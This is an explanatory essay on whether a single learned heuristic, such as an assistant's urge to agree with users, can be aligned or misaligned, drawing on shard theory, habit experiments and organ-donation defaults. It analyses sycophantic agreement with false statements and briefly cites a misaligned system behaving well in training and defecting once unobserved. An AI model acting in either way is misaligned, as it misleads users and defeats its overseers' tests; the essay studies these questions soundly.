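# Can a single learned heuristic be aligned or misaligned?

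## What is a learned heuristic, and how does it differ from a goal?

A learned heuristic is an influence on decisions that a system acquires in training and that is active only in some situations. Learned heuristics matter for artificial intelligence because developers shape many AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make whatever led to a high score more likely. A chatbot trained this way may acquire an urge to please, and an AI agent may acquire a habit of finishing whatever task it has begun. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users would want, usually ask about a system's goals, meaning the outcomes it is trying to bring about, and whether those are the right ones. That question fits heuristics badly, because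 a heuristic may not aim at any outcome.

Suppose two assistants both tend to agree with users. The first does so only when the user is right, so it agrees that Canberra is the capital of Australia but corrects a user who says Sydney. The second agrees either way. Only the second tendency may seem misaligned, but both have the same push, meaning that they make the same behavior (agreeing) more likely when active. They differ only in when they are active. Since neither tendency needs to aim at anything, comparing their goals may not distinguish them. Whether "aligned" even applies to something without a goal is open to dispute, but it helps to know first what such a thing would be and how it could arise.

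### From reward to tendency

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner offered a detailed account of human values, which they named shard theory. Their central claim is that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of their essay from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. A shard is usually a group of smaller influences that grew out of similar reinforcement.

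Their best-known example is a baby who likes juice. When the baby tastes juice, the sweetness sets off a reward signal in its brain. The brain then has to select which of the thoughts and movements just before the reward to strengthen, which researchers call credit assignment. If the baby had seen a juice pouch and reached for it, it becomes more likely to reach when a pouch is in view. On another day the pouch is out of sight, the baby moves around until it finds it, and the same process strengthens searching. Later the baby can picture where a pouch might be, and the process strengthens those thoughts too. The result is a cluster of influences that all tend to lead to juice but become active in different circumstances. In CHAI's social example, a person sees a friend smile, the reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to spend time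 with the friend or to tell a joke.

On this account, reinforcement acts on the thoughts that led to the reward, so its lasting influence is tied to the circumstances in which those thoughts occurred. That influence may spread to similar circumstances, but not necessarily to all of them. The baby can reach for a pouch without predicting or wanting a reward signal, because earlier rewards made reaching likely when a pouch is in view.

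The overview *Shard Theory* extends the claim from people to reinforcement learners in general, and presents the theory as a research programme on how an agent's reinforcement schedule relates to the values it learns. In the theory's account of the two assistants, graders would have given higher marks to answers that agreed with the user, who was right in most of the graded conversations. A tendency to agree with true statements would then have earned nearly the same marks as a tendency to agree with everything, so the marks alone do not determine which tendency the training produces.

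### What such an influence consists of

Turner later wrote out what a liking for candy might amount to if one could read it off a person's brain. It is a set of if-then rules, of which Turner gives three, with invented numbers:

- If the centre of the visual field activates the concept of candy, grab the object that activated it.
- If hunger is above 50 and the sugar level is below 6, and the plan now forming makes candy look obtainable, tell the planner to set a subgoal of getting candy.
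- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

Turner calls rules like these subshards. He imagines a few thousand of them, formed by tens of thousands of reinforcement events over a lifetime. Whether they count as one heuristic or thousands is a separate question. Turner thinks no single rule is essential. If the salivation rule were deleted, or its hunger threshold lowered from 20 to 14, the person would still like candy in the ordinary way. But if the concept of a flower replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry.

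The list also contains nothing to maximise. A goal here means an outcome that a system represents and chooses its actions to bring about, and such a system can at least roughly rank possible futures by how well they meet the goal. The grabbing rule does not rank futures. Turner calls the idea of maximising such a value a "type error", meaning that it treats the value as a quantity when it isn't one. Someone who searched for whatever activates the candy rules most strongly would probably find some strange stimulus rather than a large supply of candy.

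The three rules differ considerably in sophistication. Salivating is a reflex. The second rule needs a planner and a model of the world in which candy can be near or far. Once it fires, the person has a goal in the full sense, because they represent an outcome and search for ways to reach it. The heuristic is what produced that goal. An intelligent system can therefore still rely on heuristics, and even one that plans brilliantly can have its goals set by a rule that some passing feature of the situation triggered.

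The layers can also run in the opposite order. In their review of habit research in humans and animals, *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a model in which goal-directed control starts a sequence of habits and then stops checking the steps inside it. For example, a driver sets out for work, planning to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way. In the familiar car, habit takes over the seatbelt, the gears and the red lights, but also the route, so the driver arrives at work with the dirty clothes still on the back seat.

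### The cue is inside the system

The activation of the concept of candy in the person's head sets off Turner's first rule. A realistic plastic sweet would therefore trigger it, but real candy in an opaque bag would not. The situation is how things stand in the world, and the cue is the feature, as the system represents it, that sets the heuristic off. The situation affects the heuristic only through the cues it produces. A heuristic's trigger set consists of the situations in which it becomes active.

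This complicates the description of the first assistant. "It agrees only when the user is right" defines the trigger by a fact about the world, but the assistant can at most respond to a representation of that fact, such as "this statement matches what I have stored about Australia". That representation will sometimes be wrong, and then an assistant with a sensible cue will agree with a false statement. The cue might also be something else, such as the user sounding like an expert. If every expert-sounding user in the tests happened to be right, the assistant's behaviour would fit the first description, but it would also agree with a confident professor who was wrong.

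### Telling a habit from a goal

A heuristic and a goal can produce the same movement. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light. A person may do it because she is reading and needs to see, or out of habit when she walks into a dark room. If she does it out of habit, she may keep flipping the switch after it has broken.

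Psychologists have a test for the difference. Suppose a rat presses a lever for food. If the pressing is goal-directed, the rat's inclination to press depends on something like

P(food, if I press) × V(food)

where P is how likely pressing is to bring food and V is what food is worth to the rat now. If a habit drives the pressing, the rule is only "in this box, press", and V appears nowhere in it. So make the food worthless and watch the lever. A fall in V should reduce goal-directed pressing at once and leave habitual pressing where it was. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation.

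Adams and Dickinson reported the first such effect in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, paired with eating the pellets. A second group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Over several pairings, the first group came to eat fewer pellets than the second. The experimenters then returned both groups to the lever but delivered no pellets, and the first group pressed less. Because no pellets came, the rats could not discover at the lever that pressing now produced something disgusting. They had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

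An earlier experiment by Adams, from 1980, had the opposite result. According to Nelson, the rats had five days of training, with one session in which every press delivered a pellet and four half-hour sessions in which pellets became available at varying intervals. After the lithium chloride treatment, they pressed just as much as control rats while the lever delivered no pellets. When Adams let it deliver pellets again, the treated rats pressed less than the controls. They had therefore come to dislike the pellets, but the dislike did not affect their pressing until pellets arrived.

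Researchers came to explain the contrast mainly by the amount of training, since lever pressing responds to devaluation after moderate practice but not after extensive practice. Two further experiments are more relevant to the two assistants. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Steinfeld and Bouton gave rats a modest amount of lever training in one setting and then extended training in another. After devaluation, the rats pressed out of habit in the second setting, but their pressing was goal-directed again in the first. Rats tested in a third setting, where they had never trained, also pressed in a goal-directed way. Whether the same response was habitual or goal-directed therefore depended on the setting.

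The evidence in humans is much less clear. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to create habits in people by overtraining and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist, some over six trials and some over 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practiced longer were no more likely to keep protecting the wrist that was now safe. Even in animals, the overtraining effect does not always replicate, according to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*.

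Persistence is also imperfect evidence of a habit. Watson and colleagues note that an animal may keep responding because it is confused, or because it is exploring now that the rewards have stopped. The outcome may also still have value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this explains many apparent human habits in earlier studies, where people ate a snack until they were full and then kept pressing a key to earn more. They may have wanted some for later. When the researchers made the devalued outcome cost money instead, most participants stopped responding for it, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who continued tended to be people on whom the devaluation had not worked, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions.

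The test can also err in the opposite direction, by making a heuristic look like a goal. Turner's second candy rule requires hunger above 50, so it no longer applies once someone has eaten candy until they are full. An experimenter who saw the behaviour stop might conclude that it had been goal-directed, when only the cue had disappeared. Devaluing the candy by nausea would separate the two explanations better, because it would leave the hunger in place. The same problem arises with a chatbot. Suppose an assistant is told that a user dislikes flattery and wants every error pointed out, and it then stops agreeing with false statements. It may have been aiming at the user's approval all along, or the new instruction may have changed what the assistant represents, so that the old cue no longer appears.

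### How much of shard theory the question needs

Shard theory is a disputed hypothesis. The main objection to it as an account of people is that it leaves out top-down control. Another essay called *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares the theory with the psychology and neuroscience of learning and finds that it captures conditioning fairly well but neglects how conscious thought connects separate experiences and overrides local impulses. For example, a person on a diet reaches for the juice, remembers the diet and takes water instead. Much of what guides long-term plans also comes from what other people say and do rather than from one's own rewards. Other critics argue that a more capable AI that reflects on its own conflicting influences will have to resolve them somehow, and that the strongest influence today may not be the one that survives.

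These are serious objections to the claim that values consist entirely of shards. They are much weaker against the claim that some learned influences on decisions respond to cues regardless of outcomes, and the question about the two assistants depends only on that second claim. ErisApprentice accepts it for people, noting that conditioned drives often overwhelm conscious plans, and the behavior of Adams's rats is hard to explain without it. Showing that a particular tendency in an AI system works this way still requires evidence from that system, because agreeing with users could also be a means to some goal.

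## Can something without a goal be aligned or misaligned?

The selective assistant agrees with users only when they are right, and the indiscriminate assistant agrees either way. If neither tendency to agree has a goal, one could refuse to call either "misaligned". One could call a tendency misaligned because of what it does to the assistant, as a mechanic calls a brake unsafe because of what it does to the car. Or one could apply the word directly to whatever the heuristic makes the system do. Each position can draw on existing definitions, although those were written mostly with whole systems in mind.

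### No, because a reflex is not trying to do anything

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This influential definition, which researchers call intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an AI goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted.

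A tendency to agree that fires on a cue is a reflex. It isn't trying to please the user or do anything else, so it is more sensible to call it neither aligned nor misaligned. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that a system is "misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, that would make every reflex misaligned, including the selective assistant's, and every pocket calculator too. He probably didn't mean it that way. The bad case he went on to describe was an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, and in 2018 he had allowed that whether a system is aligned may not be a meaningful question for very limited systems.

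Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion by defining alignment as a property of goals. They call a goal aligned to the extent that it matches widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, and misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with aligned goals. For them, having a goal requires predicting outcomes, and a heuristic like "in this box, press" predicts nothing, so it has no goal to judge. Being only part of a system would not rule the heuristic out, because they allow one system to have several goals at once, some aligned and some misaligned.

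Turner's remark that it makes no sense to call value shards "perfect" or not seems to support the refusal. He was responding to the worry that an AI whose values differ even slightly from human values will search out the difference and exploit it. He replied that the system does not maximise a shard, so the shard has no ideal version to fall short of. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, makes a related point about whole systems. An intelligent system could act without a goal, and for some such systems it might not even be coherent to ask what happens if the designers get the utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that the system maximises) slightly wrong.

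But Turner and Shah both still think such things can be judged. Turner also describes a man who is kind and altruistic except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. Turner expects the man, if he knows this about himself, to avoid the house and try to get rid of the influence. So someone can be right to remove an influence even if it has no perfect form. Shah wanted to find designs without goals that do what people intend, which only makes sense if some designs without goals would do that and others wouldn't.

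The main problem with refusing to call the indiscriminate assistant misaligned is that something is wrong with it, and the intent definition has no obvious place for the fault. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the division of labour that goes with Christiano's definition: first get the agent to intend what the human wants, then make it competent enough to do it. On this scheme, any fault that is not one of intent should be one of competence. But suppose the assistant answers "Canberra" when someone asks it neutrally for the capital of Australia, and agrees with "Sydney" when a user asserts it. It has the relevant fact and can state it, so teaching it more geography would not fix the fault.

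A defender of the strict definition can say that competence includes using what one knows, so the fault is one of competence. They can add that Christiano wanted to isolate one urgent problem, and that a definition made for that purpose needn't cover every other defect. Both replies are fair, but a defender who gives them concedes that the defect is real and needs a name, and Christiano himself thought a broader definition would be defensible. The strict rule also has a consequence its defenders may not want. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to express "trying" mathematically, that asking a system what it is trying to do would not settle the matter, and that it was unclear whether the systems of the time had intent at all. A developer with those doubts would have to withhold "aligned" and "misaligned" from the whole assistant, not only from its heuristics.

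### Yes, in the way that a brake is safe or unsafe

People call a brake unsafe even though neither the brake nor the car has a goal. The standard comes from the people who ride in the car or cross the road in front of it, and the brake meets or fails that standard through its effect on how the car moves. On this derivative reading, a heuristic is aligned if it makes the system act more as people want than it would without the heuristic, and misaligned if it makes the system act less as they want.

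*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to parts that do have goals. It uses "vertical alignment" for the requirement that the goals of subsystems be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the system that contains them. A heuristic has no goal to compare, but we can compare its contribution instead. Without its tendency to agree, the indiscriminate assistant would presumably correct the user who says Sydney, so the tendency makes the assistant worse in that conversation. The selective assistant's tendency doesn't make it any less helpful to a user who is right.

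These verdicts depend on the rest of the system. Suppose developers add a step that removes agreement with false statements from the indiscriminate assistant's drafts before the user sees them. The assistant's tendency to agree is unchanged, but it now does little harm. Or suppose they connect the selective assistant to a program that treats its agreement as permission to act. A user correctly remarks that a certain command would delete the customer database, the assistant agrees, and the program runs the command. Here a heuristic that fires only on true statements causes serious harm. Comparing two heuristics therefore requires holding the rest of the system fixed.

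This lends real support to the view that only whole agents can be aligned. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that robust alignment must be a property of a system's internal organisation, or how its components are structured, interact and regulate themselves. If adding a fact-checking step can turn a misaligned heuristic into a harmless one, perhaps "misaligned" described the arrangement of components rather than the heuristic. Comparing a system with and without a heuristic can also give strange results. Suppose the indiscriminate assistant agrees with false statements because of two heuristics, an urge to please and a habit of echoing the user's wording, and either is enough on its own. If only one were removed, the assistant would still agree about Sydney, so by this comparison neither heuristic makes any difference, even though together they cause the whole problem.

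A property can belong to a part even if it depends on the part's surroundings. An engineer who approves a brake for one model of car has still said something about the brake. One can test each of the two heuristics with the other switched off, but that changes the background, and anyone reporting the result has to say so. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a derivative verdict on one heuristic is also a verdict on the system. Every heuristic in a system might improve it, given the others, and the system might still behave badly overall, just as a car can be unroadworthy even though removing any single part would make it worse.

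### Yes, if it makes the system do what people wanted

"Alignment" can also be defined without reference to what a system is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues start from what they call the behaviour alignment problem, which is how to create an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses the word similarly, for cases where a robot's behaviour violates the values of the people it affects even though its user meant no harm. In one example, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but grips too hard and crushes them. The paper counts this as misalignment of action. If the grip came from a learned reflex, the fault would lie in the reflex rather than the plan.

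On the behavioural reading, a single heuristic would be aligned if it makes the system do what people wanted. The indiscriminate assistant's tendency makes it agree with users who say Canberra is Australia's capital, which people want, but also with users who say Sydney is, which they don't. In a week when every user happened to be right, the two assistants could produce identical transcripts, and a judgement based on that week's behaviour would have to be the same for both. We therefore can't use the behavioural reading to decide whether the heuristic is aligned until someone specifies which situations count.

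The same is true of tendencies that sound better than agreeing, such as honesty. *Follow the Norm* (2026) points out that following a norm and doing harm can vary independently. A rigidly honest system may disclose private information, and a system that breaks a norm of loyalty by reporting fraud may do some good. The same push towards honesty can lead a system to tell a customer the true price or to tell a stranger someone's medical history.

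A system should be judged on the range of situations it will actually meet, with some allowance for how common each kind is. If we counted only the situations that have come up so far, the indiscriminate assistant would pass because of its lucky week. Counting every conceivable situation would fail nearly everything, including the selective assistant, since a determined person could probably construct a false statement that matches its cue for true ones. Turner likewise argues that an AI's values don't have to be acceptable in every state of mind it could enter.

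Even Christiano ended up giving such verdicts. A critic asked him about a careless human who consults a powerful question-answering AI, when some questions would lead it to pursue ends nobody wants. He replied that the AI is not aligned when someone asks it those questions, and that the human and the AI together are not aligned in situations where the human would ask them. The critic then wondered when one could call such an AI aligned without qualification, if alignment belongs to a system in a situation. That question applies at least as much to heuristics.

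Whether the indiscriminate assistant is misaligned also depends on what "what people wanted" means. Kenton and colleagues list several candidates from earlier work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, including a person's instructions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if well informed, and their interests. The user who says Sydney may be pleased when the assistant agrees, and may return to it, so the assistant does well by revealed preference. It fails by informed preference, and by the user's interests if, say, the user is about to book a flight to see the Australian parliament.

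The usual objection to behavioural definitions is that a system can behave well by luck or under pressure. *Alignment as Institutional Design* compares such a system to a society whose citizens behave only because the police are watching. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* itself counts doing the right thing for the wrong internal reasons as a kind of misalignment, partly because the robot's failures are then hard to anticipate. *Follow the Norm* uses a narrower definition, in which misaligned behaviour must depart from a norm, do harm and come with a self-interested justification. By that standard, the assistant that agrees indiscriminately would be misaligned only if it offered a self-serving reason for agreeing.

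For a heuristic, however, "the wrong reason" can mean little except the wrong cue. If an assistant relies on the user sounding like an expert, the fault is still in how it behaves, but in a situation that hasn't come up yet. The complaint is then only that we should consider more situations.

This reply would not work for goals. Ngo and colleagues describe how a system with a misaligned goal might behave well throughout training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else, then stop behaving well once it detects that training is over. Such a system partly controls what a test reveals. A heuristic has no such plan, but if its cue happens to be missing from every test, the results could look equally reassuring.

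### How much of this is about a word?

Suppose a team of developers decides never to use "aligned" for anything without a goal. They still have two assistants and want to release the selective one. They need to be able to say that the other assistant endorses false statements, that its agreement is a fault only in those cases, and that retraining should reduce agreement there without making the assistant quibble with people who are right. They couldn't express the difference they need to fix if they could say only that neither tendency has a goal.

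"Reliable" is a poor substitute. The indiscriminate assistant agrees more reliably than the other, but reliability is a merit only once we know what the heuristic is supposed to do, which is the question here. "Well targeted" is much better because it refers to the situations that trigger the heuristic, which is where the two assistants differ. However, it implies that the heuristic should be active in some situations. A tendency to insult users could be precisely targeted even though it should never be active. The phrase also leaves out how strong the heuristic's effect should be. An assistant might agree only with true statements, but so effusively that its users stop checking anything else it tells them.

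Someone who refuses to call a heuristic "aligned" and someone who uses the word to describe its behaviour can accept the same description of the indiscriminate assistant and recommend the same retraining. To that extent, they disagree only about the word. It seems reasonable to use it for heuristics in the behavioural sense, as long as people say which situations they mean and hold the rest of the system fixed.

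A disagreement remains about what the word "misaligned" leads people to expect. A misaligned goal tends to get more dangerous as the system improves. Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions can make a system pursue the wrong goal more competently, and that a system optimising strongly for such a goal will exploit even small loopholes in its constraints. A simple heuristic doesn't involve this kind of search. If developers train the indiscriminate assistant never to write "you're right", the heuristic itself will not produce a search for another way to agree. Reserving "misaligned" for goals preserves this contrast, which is probably the best argument for Christiano's restriction. But the contrast is not always clear. Turner's second candy rule directs a planner to obtain candy, and once the rule has fired, the planner does search for ways to get it.

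## Why would the verdict depend on what triggers the heuristic?

The indiscriminate assistant's fault is that it agrees in the wrong situations, and psychologists have long judged human heuristics in much the same way. Gigerenzer (2010) argued in *Moral Satisficing* that the heuristics behind people's moral behaviour are "not good or bad per se", but only in relation to the environments where people use them. He defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores some of the available information and doesn't try to compute the best possible choice. A tendency to agree in response to a cue fits this definition, although he was writing about people, not AI.

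He built on the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also studied how people decide with limited time and information. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing ability of whoever faces it as the other. Nobody can work out how scissors cut by looking at only one blade. Simon applied this idea to people and to "all physical symbol systems", which in his usage included computers, though nearly all the evidence for it is about people.

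### The same rule in two countries

Gigerenzer's main example is a rule that he thinks most people follow: if there is a default, do nothing about it. He uses it to explain why organ donation rates differ so much between countries. When he wrote, about 28% of people in the United States and 12% in Germany had signed a donor card, while 99.9% of people in France and Austria were potential donors. Germans become donors only if they opt in, while Austrians are donors unless they opt out, so following the same rule has opposite results in the two countries. Austrians are unlikely to be that much kinder than Germans. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since a Dutch campaign that sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million had practically no effect.

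Whether that is good depends partly on what people want. In a survey that Gigerenzer cites, 69% of Danes and 81% of Swedes said they were willing to donate an organ after death. But about 4% of Danes and 86% of Swedes were potential donors, because Denmark had an opt-in law and Sweden an opt-out law. Doing nothing therefore went against the wishes of most Danes and matched those of most Swedes. It presumably also made donors of some Swedes who didn't want to be, so the rule gives the wrong result in both countries, but much more often in Denmark. Gigerenzer declines to say which goals people ought to have, and asks only how well a heuristic serves a goal they have already chosen. Judging a heuristic therefore requires a standard as well as an environment, and for an AI system the standard is what people want from it.

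In an online experiment, American participants imagined that they had just moved to a new state and could confirm or change their donor status without effort. When the default was to be a donor, more than 80% ended up as donors, against about half as many when the default was not to be one. A third group had no default, and a large majority of them signed up. Gigerenzer points out that the rule can't apply without a default, so this group shows roughly what people choose when they aren't following it. By that comparison, the rule made little difference when the default was to be a donor, but it kept many willing people from signing up when the default was not to be one.

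But research on actual donations, rather than donor registrations, gives much less reason to think that a new default saves lives. Gigerenzer cited an estimate that donation rates were 25–30% higher in countries with presumed-consent (opt-out) laws, after accounting for other influences. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed the evidence and also concluded that donation and transplantation are higher under presumed consent, but they called the default one factor among many. Countries with different laws also differ in their hospitals, religions and numbers of fatal road accidents, so comparisons between them can mislead. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* describes the evidence as mixed.

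Following the same country before and after it changes its law avoids some of these problems. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds that someone would become a donor after death rose by about 2.7% a year under either law. Switching to opt-out had no clear effect, with an estimated 1.7% drop in the odds and plausible values on both sides of zero. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept an opt-in law. Donors after death rose by 7%, a difference that could easily be chance, although Argentina and Wales had clear increases. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 29%. Surveys and experiments by the same team suggest that this was partly because people thought the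 new law had already met the need for organs.

Families seem to be the main obstacle to organ donation after death. England and the Netherlands switched to opt-out consent in 2020, and Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) found in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* that fewer than half of families there agree to donation when the dead person had simply not objected. In such cases, relatives have little evidence of what the person wanted. Dallacker and colleagues add that Spain adopted an opt-out law in 1979, but its donation rates began to rise only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators.

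These results count heavily against Gigerenzer's policy advice that better defaults could save thousands of lives a year. They are much weaker evidence against his claim that one rule has opposite results in different places, since registrations do differ between countries. They also show that the value of what a heuristic leads someone to do can depend on what other people do next. An Austrian who does nothing is registered as an organ donor, but registration may achieve little if the family can refuse.

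The donation example is strictly about environments rather than triggers. A default triggers the rule in both Germany and Austria, but leaving the default alone has different results. Another of Gigerenzer's heuristics shows the role of the trigger better: if a person is an authority, follow requests. It serves patients well when a competent doctor tells them to take a medicine. But in one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and 65% of them continued to 450 volts. (The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that.) Gigerenzer notes that the mere sign of authority, such as a white coat, can trigger the heuristic. Someone who needed better evidence before obeying would have the same tendency to obey, but would act on it in fewer of the situations where it does harm.

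### Adding up the cases

The proposal can be put exactly. Sort the situations that a system meets into kinds, and write c for any one kind. Three quantities then matter:

- P(c) is how common the kind is, as a share of all the situations the system meets. Together these shares are the situation mix.
- T(c) is the chance that the heuristic fires in a situation of that kind. It is a graded version of the trigger set, needed because a heuristic may fire in some situations of a kind and not in others.
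- v(c) is how much better or worse the system's conduct is with the push than without it, with the rest of the system held fixed.

The verdict is the sum, over all the kinds, of the three multiplied together:

V = Σ P(c) × T(c) × v(c)

The heuristic is aligned in the behavioural sense if V is positive, meaning that it improves the system's conduct on the whole, and misaligned if V is negative. The size of V indicates how much the heuristic matters, so one that rarely fires but always helps has a small positive V. These three quantities may leave something out.

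Because v(c) compares what the system does with and without the heuristic's push, the heuristic isn't credited for what the system would have done anyway. If the assistant would have confirmed that Canberra is the capital of Australia without any push to agree, the push has a value of 0 in that conversation. The example below gives a value of +1 to agreeing with a user who is right, which assumes that the assistant would otherwise have hedged or quibbled.

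Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states an opinion or a fact in each of 1,000 conversations. In 700 of them the user is right, and agreeing is worth +1. In 250 the user has made a small mistake, such as the year a film came out, and agreeing is worth −1. In the other 50 the mistake is serious, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine, and agreeing is worth −20. An indiscriminate urge to agree fires in every conversation, while a narrower urge fires whenever the user is right, but in only 20% of the conversations with a small mistake and 2% of those with a serious one. The narrower urge is a more realistic version of the selective assistant's tendency, since its cue is good but not perfect.

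| Kind of conversation | Number | Value of agreeing | Total if the urge always fires | How often the narrower urge fires | Total for the narrower urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 700 | +1 | +700 | 100% | +700 |
| Small mistake | 250 | −1 | −250 | 20% | −50 |
| Grave mistake | 50 | −20 | −1,000 | 2% | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | | −550 | | +630 |

Dividing the totals by 1,000 gives V, which is −0.55 for the indiscriminate urge and +0.63 for the narrower one. The push, the values and the mix are the same for both, so the difference in triggers alone makes the first heuristic misaligned and the second aligned.

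The gap between the two totals is 1,180 points, and 980 of those come from just 49 conversations, which contain a grave mistake and trigger only the indiscriminate urge. Making a heuristic fire less often is not enough if it still fires in the wrong conversations. If the indiscriminate urge fired at random in a fifth of all conversations, its total would be −110, which is less harmful but still negative.

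The values are guesses, but they can be quite far off without changing either verdict. The indiscriminate urge is negative as long as a grave mistake counts more than 9 times as much as a right agreement. The narrower urge stays positive until a grave mistake counts 650 times as much. One person could set this ratio at 15 and another at 500, and they would still agree about both heuristics.

Under the formula, a heuristic should ideally fire wherever v(c) is positive and not fire wherever it is negative, however common each kind of situation is. If heuristics could distinguish the kinds perfectly, we could specify the ideal triggers without knowing the mix. But a heuristic responds to a cue, such as a confident tone, and people can sound confident whether they are right, slightly wrong or dangerously wrong. Whether the heuristic should respond to that tone depends on how often people who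 sound confident fall into each group, which depends on the mix.

### Moving the heuristic somewhere else

Suppose developers move the assistant with the narrower urge, unchanged, to a service where people ask about their medicines. Out of 1,000 conversations there, the user is right in 200, makes a small mistake in 300 and makes a grave one in 500. The urge fires in all 200 conversations where the user is right, 60 with a small mistake and 10 with a grave one. Its total is 200 − 60 − 200 = −60, so a heuristic that was aligned in the old setting is misaligned in the new one.

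Nothing inside the assistant has changed, and the urge still fires in only 2% of conversations with a grave mistake. But conversations with a grave mistake are now ten times as common, and those in which the user is right are much rarer. Among conversations in which the urge fires, the share involving a grave mistake has therefore risen from 1 in 751 to 1 in 27.

The verdict therefore depends on both the heuristic and the mix of situations in which the assistant is used, so inspecting the network isn't enough to reach it. An engineer who knew which cues triggered the urge, and how the assistant would behave each time, would still need to know who was going to use the assistant and for what. Philosophers have met a similar problem with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded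 Rationality*, argues that existing versions of the view can't handle reasoning processes that are reliable in some environments and unreliable in others, although cognitive scientists know that such processes exist. Dusi proposes making judgements of reliability depend more on context.

For some heuristics the mix hardly matters. V can't be negative in any mix if the heuristic never fires where its push does harm, and it can't be positive for a tendency to insult people if insults always make things worse. For most heuristics, the sign of V probably depends on the mix. Even the two results above assume that v(c) stays the same when the system moves to a new setting, which it may not. For example, agreeing with a true statement became harmful when the selective assistant was connected to a program that treated its agreement as permission to delete a database.

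The verdict on a heuristic can also change without changing which of two heuristics is better. In the medicines service, the indiscriminate urge would score 200 − 300 − 10,000 = −10,100. A developer who must install one of the two should still choose the narrower urge, which scores far higher. A developer who could remove the urge altogether should do so in the medicines service but keep it in the old setting.

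The mix of situations that trigger a heuristic can also change without anyone moving the system. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, warn that a mental process that exploits a regularity in its environment may fail because environments don't always stay stable. One of their examples is guessing the odds of a gamble by assuming that the bigger the prize, the smaller the chance of winning it. This usually works because, they argue, large prizes attract more competitors and so become harder to win. Where a market is new or the resource is unlimited, there is no reason to expect this pattern, and the rule may mislead. They conclude that researchers need a theory of why an environment has its structure, not just a description of it.

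For an assistant, this means asking why its users say what they say. An assistant that tends to agree may attract people who want agreement, or its users may get used to not checking. In either case the heuristic would change the mix of cases that trigger it, and a developer who measured P(c) before release would be using the wrong numbers afterwards. The fall in living donors is a human example of a related problem. The laws were meant to affect donation after death, and counting only deceased donors would have missed the largest effect that Güntürkün and colleagues found.

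### When nobody knows the mix

Gigerenzer might well object to the formula because it has the same form as an expected value, which is the sum of each possible consequence's value multiplied by its probability. In *Moral Satisficing* he argues that such sums find the best choice only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where someone knows all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities. Most important decisions don't meet these conditions. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points out that Savage thought even planning a picnic was too uncertain to qualify.

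Using bad estimates can also be worse than using none. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best way to divide money among investments, but Gigerenzer reports that Markowitz divided his own retirement savings equally among the options. Researchers who compared the two approaches found that equal division did better, even though the calculation used ten years of stock data. With 50 investments to choose from, the calculation would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

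Part of this objection doesn't apply, because the formula is for people judging a heuristic, and the assistant doesn't have to compute anything during a conversation. Gigerenzer's own approach also needs some way of scoring, since he describes it as finding out in which world one strategy is better than another "as measured by some currency". But he is right that estimates are a problem, and the problem is worst for the situations that matter most. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a grave mistake, and a developer reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains a grave mistake, in which case the developer would calculate V without what may be its largest term.

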